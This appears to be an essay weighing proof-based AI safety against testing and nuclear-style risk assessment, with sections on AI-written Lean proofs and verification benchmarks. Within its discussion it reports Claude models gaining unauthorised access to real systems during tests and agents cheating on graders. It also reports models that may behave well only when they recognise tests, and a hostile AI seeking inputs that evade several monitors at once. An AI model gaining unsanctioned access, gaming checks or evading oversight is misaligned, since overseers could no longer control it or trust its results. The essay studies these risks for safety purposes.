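If a weight on a spring has an energy of 1 joule and the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting position. This limit holds until the spring fails or somebody pushes the weight, and it can be found without calculating where the weight will be at any particular moment. Nobody knows of a comparably simple law for brains or large neural networks, and Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems will probably stay hard to predict.

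Dickson's claims about models and data are strongest where people are involved. Suppose a company wants to prove that a chatbot's reply will not misinform anyone. The user might post the reply online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the company doesn't know whose mind to model. It would also need a definition of misinformation that covers a genuine photo shown in a misleading context. As for data, scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

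Omohundro mostly answered by narrowing the aim. He and Tegmark wanted software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and trustworthy records of how machines were built and maintained. He wrote that they were not proposing, at least not yet, to prove which DNA sequences are safe or to detect bad thoughts in huge networks. The narrower aim is sensible, but by adopting it Omohundro concedes a great deal to Dickson.

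Even this programme has a limit unrelated to biology. One commenter who likes proof-carrying code argued that proving a program resists every attack on it is difficult but possible in principle, because the proof is about the program itself. Proving that the program never harms anyone else's system is much harder, because it might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. To rule that out, the prover would need an exact description of every server the program might contact. Proving that an assistant will never help cause a mass-casualty event would likewise require an exact description of the people it might interact with.

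Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, as it has. He doubted that it would supply the missing models, because human experts have already put millions of hours into fields such as biological modelling, and he expected the first human-level AI to be no better than such an expert. This claim about timing is the weakest of his five, because a company with one expert-level AI can run many copies of it. But biologists also learn from experiments, and more experts would not make a cell culture grow faster or a clinical trial finish sooner.

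His last claim raises a problem for anyone who uses AI over the internet, because a customer who receives a valid proof about a chatbot can't tell whether the company is running that chatbot. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and provides a digitally signed report of what it is running. The customer would then be relying on both the hardware and the signature.

Other commenters thought Dickson had demanded too much. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a limit on the probability of harm, which need not be zero. Dickson replied that nobody would care about a guarantee that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen at most 1% of the time. He was right about 1%, but a guarantee of one in a billion would be extremely valuable. His better point was that even a weak guarantee about such a machine would probably need nearly as much modelling as a strong one.

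### Is this DNA sequence harmless?

Critics of provable safety most often use the example of DNA synthesis, in which a machine builds DNA to order. Zac Hatfield-Dodds discussed it in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers that checks programs against stated properties by trying many random inputs. He wants formal verification to be part of safety research but thinks some papers greatly overclaim.

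Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the program that is supposed to meet it, and reality. Errors can enter between any two of these. He argues that guaranteed safe AI, which uses a world model, a specification and a verifier, moves the problem without solving it, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

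To prove that a sequence s is harmless to humans, a biologist would have to establish something like this:

for every use u, every person p and all conditions c, s does no harm

The uses are already a problem, because a sequence could do harm as part of a virus or in other ways, such as by being inserted into a person's cells. People differ in age, health and immunity. The conditions include whatever else is in the body and how an infection would spread between people. The biologist would need reliable laws for predicting which molecules the sequence produces, how those molecules affect cells, and how the changes in cells affect the whole body.

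Those laws don't exist. Hatfield-Dodds says that nobody knows what all human DNA does, and that scientists recently found unfamiliar RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. The proof would also need quantum chemistry. He describes the demand as "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Simulation does not avoid this problem. Dickson cites a 2022 study at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that modelled 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating one body for one year would therefore cover about 10¹⁸ times as much cell time, and human cells are far more complicated than the one in the study. The biologist would then have to repeat the simulation for other people and other uses.

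Both critics are attacking the most ambitious version of the idea, though they didn't invent it. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans". But the same paper also gives the much more modest example of a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro defended something closer to the modest version. A regulator or a committee would approve sequences and sign them digitally, and the machine would have to satisfy this rule:

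if the machine makes s, then s carries a valid signature

The rule mentions no bodies, cells or diseases, so engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's control software follows it. Unlike a list of banned sequences, it also covers sequences that nobody has thought of, because the machine refuses anything unsigned. However, researchers often want new sequences, and each of those would have to wait for approval.

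Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say that this also moves the problem instead of solving it, since a committee must now decide what is harmless. But committees already make such decisions for high-security laboratories, and the proof would add assurance that nobody can use this machine to bypass the committee's decisions. This is worth having if the verified software is properly connected to the rest of the machine and nobody can forge a signature. Engineers have made both kinds of assumption before, with mixed results.

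### Failures between proved parts

WPA2, long the usual protection for Wi-Fi networks, failed despite mathematical proofs of its security. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, the "four-way handshake", which gives both a fresh secret key. The phone then encrypts each packet of data with that key and a counter that goes up by one each time. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and three colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays the messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value is used twice with the same key.

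In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK. According to Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in more than a decade, apart from guessing the password. KRACK works like this:

1. The router sends the third message, and the phone installs the key and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply.
3. The router assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
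4. The phone installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter to zero.

The phone now encrypts new packets with values it has already used. To see why this is dangerous, imagine a cipher that adds a secret digit to each digit of a message and keeps only the last digit of the sum. If the secret digit is 7, a 4 becomes 1 and a 9 becomes 6. If the phone used the same secret digit both times, an attacker who sees 1 and 6 knows, without knowing the secret digit, that the two original digits differ by 5, just as 1 and 6 do. Anyone who can guess the first message can then read the second.

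Both theorems were correct. The key stayed secret, as the handshake proof guaranteed, and the encryption proof no longer applied because the counter had repeated. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had studied the two parts closely, but apparently nobody had studied them together. He also blames the standard, which did not formally describe the handshake's states, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode. On Android 6, the repeated message made the phone install a key of all zeros.

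Green thought analysing the combination by hand was close to the limit of what people can do. One of his readers disagreed, saying a combined proof would have been easy and would have exposed the bug if the standards body had asked for one. Other researchers have since built a model that combines the handshake and the encryption and includes an attacker who can exploit repeated counters. The model reproduced the attack, and the researchers proved that certain fixes prevent it and many related attacks. So a better specification could have caught KRACK, but these researchers already knew what to look for.

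Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures systematically. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to networks, disks and memory | 11 | A server discarded its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
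| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted tool could report an incorrect program as correct |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | Nothing required a repeated request to take effect only once |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | None |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One crash happened inside a function that came from verified code. The function ran out of memory when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't cover how much memory the function would need.

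IronFleet's specification left out a requirement that the program itself met. The program had code to stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, which matters if the request is to pay a bill. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the property they had set out to prove didn't include that requirement. The two groups of experts had understood the same technical term differently, even though it was far more precise than "harm".

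The study is also good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code. The risky code was only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. The team's testing kit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. These were three research prototypes, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

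A DNA synthesizer's connecting code might be equally short, and engineers could test it as thoroughly. A general assistant is connected to the world through everyone who reads its replies, and engineers have no testing kit for that connection.

Verified software also needs hardware that behaves as the proof assumes. An attack known as Rowhammer flips bits in memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, a change that correct programs don't account for. Omohundro himself raised this attack and said that designers have been losing to attackers as memory chips get denser. He wants proofs to extend down to the electronics.

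### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

Proofs that digital signatures are hard to forge assume that some mathematical problem can't be solved quickly. The evidence for that assumption is mostly that able people have tried and failed. If somebody finds a fast method, the theorem will still be true, but it will no longer protect anything. The synthesizer would still make only sequences with valid signatures, as proved, but a valid signature would no longer mean that the committee had approved the sequence.

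This worry became more than theoretical in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so they "have always existed". Any proof that assumed the cryptography had no such flaws was therefore weaker than it looked from the start.

The companies disclosed very little else. They named no algorithms, and they say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the White House's cyber office and two security agencies said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat"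 to it. Before the companies' announcement, experts quoted by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the rumours about which algorithms are affected. Several well-informed people pointed to elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics behind many signatures, but one was inferring this from official guidance and another relied on an unnamed source. Soghoian warns that such clues may be wrong. Cryptographers also use "broken" more loosely than most people do. If the best attack on a scheme fell from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, it would be about 270 million times faster, and a cryptographer might call the scheme broken even though the attack would still be far beyond any existing computer.

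So it is unclear whether anyone can forge a signature that people rely on today. The announcement matters for provable safety mainly because of who found the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That trust is reasonable if future attackers are about as good at mathematics as past ones. But Tegmark and Omohundro want their hardware to withstand a superintelligence, and human mathematicians' failure to break a system is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too.

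Replacing a weak scheme is straightforward for a website but could be hard for the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. A chip that nobody can alter will keep accepting the old signatures, while one that accepts updates can be repaired but needs a way to recognise a genuine update, normally another signature. The post-quantum standards would help, since they use different mathematics, but they also rest on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

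Omohundro saw this danger in 2024. He wrote that much of today's public-key cryptography rests on doubtful assumptions, and he recommended methods that don't depend on any problem being hard to solve. The toy cipher becomes one of these if its secret digits are completely random, as numerous as the digits of the message and never used twice. Every possible message is then equally likely from the attacker's point of view, and no amount of intelligence helps. But the two sides must share all those digits in advance. There is also no such method for ordinary signatures, because an attacker with unlimited guesses can always forge them.

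Many safety proofs don't depend on cryptography, including a proof that a network's output stays below some limit and the calculation that a dam will probably not overflow. Some discouraging results do, such as the theorem that suppliers can hide undetectable backdoors in networks, which assumes that certain problems are hard to solve. If one of those problems turned out to be easy, testers might be able to find the backdoors. Nothing in the announcement suggests that this has happened.

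### What defenders can offer

The best reply to the sceptics is that engineers don't need a complete model of the world if they choose a cautious one. In 2015, for example, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They assumed that aircraft respond properly to the advice and have no mechanical faults, and proved what follows, without modelling pilots' minds or the weather in detail. Those assumptions sometimes fail, but aviation authorities can check how often, which is much easier than checking a theory of human nature.

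Omohundro applies the same caution to cases that nobody can model, arguing that a company should not expose the public to a system if it can't put a limit on the system's danger. This rule is practical for a DNA synthesizer, which can refuse unfamiliar sequences and remain useful, but not for a general assistant.

Defenders can also include the possibility of false assumptions in the guarantee. If a proof limits the risk to ε when all its assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

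probability of harm ≤ ε + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose the proof about the synthesizer leaves no risk, so that ε is zero. Suppose also that in a given year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody forges a signature, a 0.5% chance that somebody tampers with the machine undetected, and a 1% chance that the committee approves something dangerous. The total risk is then at most 1.6%, and most of it comes from the committee. Improving the proof would not reduce this figure, but adding a second committee might. Somebody has to estimate the three probabilities, though, and Dickson expects to get estimates of this kind instead of guarantees. He is right that the total is no longer purely a theorem, but it is still a better basis for a decision than a proof that leaves out its assumptions.

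AI could help write the specifications. Omohundro expects it to translate engineering handbooks, design rules and manuals into formal language, so that a computer can check whether a design follows them. He adds that any competent programmer already has an argument for why a program is correct, and that a formal version is typically only 4 to 10 times as long as an informal one. Translation seems plausible for handbooks, which are already fairly precise. A translation of "help cause" into logic would also be precise, but people would have to read it and decide whether it meant what they wanted. Experts can easily differ about that, as IronFleet's specification shows.

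Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing a specification by deliberately breaking the program, switching off one feature at a time, and checking whether it still passes verification. If it does, either the feature was unnecessary or the specification has a gap. They built a tool that does this automatically, and an AI could try far more changes than a person would. But the test can only find a gap if the program already contains the protection that the specification fails to require. IronFleet's programmers had thought of repeated requests, so there were seven lines to change, but the test would miss a danger that nobody had thought of.

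## How far does AI that writes proofs change the picture?

AI has made proofs much easier to find, especially in mathematics, but people still have to decide what to prove. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that people might soon use AI to prove properties of programs "vastly faster and better than is possible today". Their plan for hardware that runs only proved code depends on that speedup.

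The best-known example of how much work such proofs used to take is seL4, a verified operating-system core. The core controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory, so a bug in it can expose everything else. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. Designing and writing the code took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Even so, the team had to assume that the hardware, the compiler and some 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly.

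### Trusting a proof nobody has read

Klein and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. For the toy network from the first section, part of a proof might look like this:

1. x ≤ 1 (assumed)
2. if x ≤ 1, then 2x − 1 ≤ 1 (proved earlier)
3. 2x − 1 ≤ 1 (from 1 and 2)

The checker has a short list of rules. One of them allows it to conclude Q from "P" and "if P, then Q", so it accepts the third line. As with proof-carrying code, it doesn't matter who wrote the line. The rest of the proof assistant, including any AI that suggests steps, can be full of mistakes, because the checker will reject a bad step. Someone who trusts this small checker only has to read the statement of the theorem and the axioms it depends on.

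The core can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's checker had skipped part of a definition. The false proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report.

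They also began to use verified checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote under heavy human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's older checker verified that proof. A compiler bug could still cause errors, so Lean also includes a translation of con-leche into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

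Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to write the code and the proofs but never the checker, so practice has already departed from their plan. This seems reasonable as long as checkers written by people must also accept the proofs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried AI agents would exploit bugs in Lean instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

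### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check.)

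They had confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that several checkers accepted the proof. To confirm that the code proved the right statement, they put that statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem Alpöge's code proved. The checkers ran on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

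*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, adding the conclusion as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

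On November 25, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Six checkers accepted it. People are still working out why the proof works. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of AI reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but proves none of them outright.

The proof is very strong evidence for the first half of Tegmark and Omohundro's idea, that people can safely accept a proof from an author they don't understand. It also shows how much less work formal proofs now take. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. According to Anthropic, Claude took 11 days in 2026 to write 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's last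 theorem, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. On those figures, Claude wrote as many lines in half an hour as a person working on the Kepler proof wrote in a year. But line counts clearly exaggerate the gain, because the Riemann proof shrank so much within a week.

### AI that writes verified programs

Progress on software has also been fast, but from a lower base. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested AI on what they call vericoding. The AI receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. In one task, the AI has to write a function that adds two binary numbers and prove that the result always equals their sum.

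The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Verus and Lean. Nine models tried the tasks that passed quality checks, with five attempts at most of them:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny fills in much of a proof automatically, which probably helps the models. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. But most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines.

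Results in Lean improved in 2026. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a method that raised the success rate on one set of Lean tasks from 15% to 55% with little computing power. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole projects with many connected parts. They translated 43 real software projects into Lean and wrote 2,705 specifications for them, for example, that a newly opened bank account has a balance of zero. With 90 minutes for each project, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, satisfied 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent.

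Most of the failures were in specifications about a whole project, which need a chain of supporting theorems. The agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building up theorems they could reuse. The grader also rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected verified code to run just as fast as unverified code.

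GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof for a project. That is roughly 17 lines of proof per line of code, not much better than seL4's 23, but the agent took at most 90 minutes. The difficulty is scale, since seL4 has more than 100 times as much code. Newer models would probably do better on these projects, but nobody seems to have shown that an AI can build and verify something like seL4 on its own.

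Few pieces of software with AI-written proofs are in everyday use. The clearest examples are Lean's own new checkers. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who can access what, but there is no sign that AI wrote those proofs. Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then test whether the production code behaves like the model.

Faster proof-writing also helps much more with ordinary code than with neural networks. An AI can find a proof faster than a person, but some networks may have no short proof to find. The Riemann proof is not evidence that a network with billions of weights would be easier to verify.

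### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A checker can't tell whether a statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

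In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. The new version required only that the sum of the two primes minus the even number be 0. Lean gives 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, so 6 − 20 = 0. Under the altered version, 3 + 3 is therefore a correct answer for 20, and for every other even number from 6 up. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

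This also happens by accident. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful vericoding results and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of these successes the AI had proved something other than what the designers wanted. A specification for a sorting program is too weak, for example, if it requires only that the output be in order, because a program that always returns an empty list will pass. An AI that looks for the easiest proof will tend to find such gaps.

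A specification can also contradict itself. Suppose the world model for the dam in the earlier section puts the chance of a storm at 1% in one place and, by mistake, at 3% in another. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an AI could prove both that the dam never overflows and that it overflows every day.

A formal proof doesn't always match the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, Buzzard writes, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean theorem is still proved, but checking it doesn't verify the written argument.

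### How people check a statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. Its statement in Mathlib amounts to this, where ζ is Riemann's zeta function:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal version of the statement, so Alpöge and Claude didn't get to choose what to prove. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the statement meant long before anyone used Lean.

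Mathematics isn't always this simple. An AI company called Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That reasoning works because mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. It wouldn't work for a new safety specification, which might be easy to prove because it is too weak.

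There are several ways to test a statement. Trying the number 20 shows that Karazoupis's version of Goldbach is false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works out what each clause in the statements of the Riemann theorems excludes. Ye and colleagues let AI agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that it contradicts another one. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, and it would catch the dam's two storm rates. But the method can't detect a consistent specification that fails to capture what people wanted.

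Working slowly through a proof also helped people find mistakes in what they were trying to prove. While proving the first part of the seL4 theorem, Klein and colleagues made some 300 changes to the specification, many because they had found mistakes in the design. If an AI finishes the proof in an afternoon, people have less time to notice that they specified the wrong thing. The AI can look for such mistakes itself, as the agents in *Vero* did, but only if someone asks it to.

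None of these tests would be enough for the company with the assistant. Its engineers could try a definition of "help cause" on a thousand past cases and correct it wherever it disagreed with their judgement. But they would have no agreed definition to compare it with, unlike mathematicians, who had one for the Riemann hypothesis, and an attacker would look for a case the engineers hadn't tried.

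### Whose predictions have held

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 prediction has proved right for mathematics, sooner than most people would have guessed at the time. Hales quotes a similar forecast from January 2026 by the computer scientist Josef Urban, that translating mathematics into formal proofs might become "quite easy and ubiquitous" within the year. That has largely happened. The 2023 prediction is about half fulfilled for software, because AI can verify small programs quickly but often fails on larger ones.

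Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to speed up interpretability enough to help convert a network's knowledge into verified code. So far, that has happened only for tiny networks.

The sceptics' main predictions have held up too. The Riemann proof doesn't count against Dickson or Hatfield-Dodds, whose main objections were about models of the world. It also doesn't test Dickson's claim that AI won't help much with such models until it is superintelligent, because a proof about prime numbers needs no measurements. A better test would be an AI that wrote a model of, say, how a virus infects a cell, if laboratory experiments then confirmed the model's predictions.

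## Is proof the right standard for safety?

Testing alone is far too weak a standard for preventing catastrophes, but proof is stricter than anything regulators demand of nuclear power stations. They rely on risk calculations, layers of protection and permanent inspection. The leading AI developers have begun to borrow these methods, though outside reviewers have found serious gaps in how the developers use them.

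### What clean tests can show

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing n tests in a row falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean tests, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1%. To claim a rate below one in a billion, the developer needs about three billion clean tests.

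Aviation regulators set roughly that limit, per hour of flight, for any system failure that would crash an airliner. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not show that software meets such a limit, because a single test computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure.

A popular chatbot can write three billion replies within days, so its developer could collect enough cases to test for a failure rate of one in a billion. But at three billion replies a week, that rate would mean about three failures a week, which is far too many if a failure means helping to kill a thousand people. To show that such failures happen less than once a century, the developer would need about three centuries of use without a failure, even if its reviewers could catch every one. If they caught only half, it would need twice as long.

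The measured rate of serious incidents depends heavily on which tests the developer counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the real internet. A first scan flagged only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts for possible internet access. An earlier search covered only cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, a rate more than 2,500 times as high. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had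 overlooked some of the relevant transcripts.

The 3/n rule also holds only if future cases resemble the tests, and an attacker will deliberately choose cases that don't. If one wording in a billion gets a dangerous reply, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

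Testing is even less informative if a model can recognise tests. Suppose its developers think there is a 99% chance that it is safe and a 1% chance that it behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. The model would pass every test in either case, so after it passes a million tests, the chance that it is unsafe is still 1%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, said in its March review that this problem was its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage (METR, 2026).

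The best argument for demanding more than tests comes from the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers had learned why bridges stand up, so they no longer had to build one and wait to see if it fell. This history supports theory more strongly than it supports proof, because nobody proved that the later bridges would survive every flood or collision. Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept this, since they want developers to make a positive case for safety that includes numbers but allow it to rest on experiments, theory or both.

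### What nuclear regulators ask for

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so without cooling the core can melt. To estimate how often this will happen, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which means listing the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and calculating the chance of each. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails one time in 100, and a last cooling system that needs no electricity fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

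1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/2,000,000

The engineers add up the results for all the chains and compare the total with a target. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. For a large early release of radioactive material, the benchmark is one per 100,000 reactor-years.

Nobody could establish these figures just by running reactors and counting accidents. By the 3/n rule, confirming the first figure would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, and the world's power reactors together have run for only a little over 20,000. At least five have suffered severe core damage in that time, including three at Fukushima in Japan.

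The calculation is most likely to be wrong where it assumes that failures are independent. If a flood or another shared cause also disables both generators in one power loss out of 1,000, the risk in the example rises elevenfold. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out nearly all the plant's emergency generators at once. Regulators therefore want protection that still works if the calculation is wrong. Metal tubes seal in the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the core, and in most plants a strong containment building surrounds the vessel. The American regulator also bases its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and can order a plant to shut down.

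If Sutskever's phrase "safe like nuclear safety" meant all this, SSI would have to say which accidents it aims to prevent, accept a numerical limit on their frequency, calculate the risk, add safeguards that don't depend on the calculation, and let in outsiders with the power to stop it. SSI has published no plan to do any of this.

Even then, it would not have a proof. A nuclear risk assessment is a reasoned estimate, because its failure rates come from measurements and expert judgement and its list of accidents may be incomplete.

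The probability of failure would also be harder to calculate for AI. Engineers know how often pumps fail because they have watched thousands of similar pumps for decades, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest multiplying failure rates for AI too, for instance by having several different models look for malicious inputs. This works if the detectors fail independently. But a hostile AI could look for the one action that gets past all of them, much as the tsunami disabled several generators at once.

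### What developers offer instead

Many industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should not continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

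OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's current safeguards. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this helps only if a person or monitor notices the problem in time. OpenAI also reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

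OpenAI has also let in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This resembles nuclear inspection, but the company being inspected chose the inspectors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older document that OpenAI began to rewrite in August 2026, the company's leaders also make the final decision:

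| | American nuclear power | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, as a goal | Risks must be "sufficiently minimized" |
| Layers | Fuel tubes, reactor vessel, containment building | Offline training, monitoring, a central way to halt jobs |
| Outside checks | Government inspectors based at every plant | Assessors from four organisations that OpenAI chose |
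| Who decides | The government regulator | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of its board |

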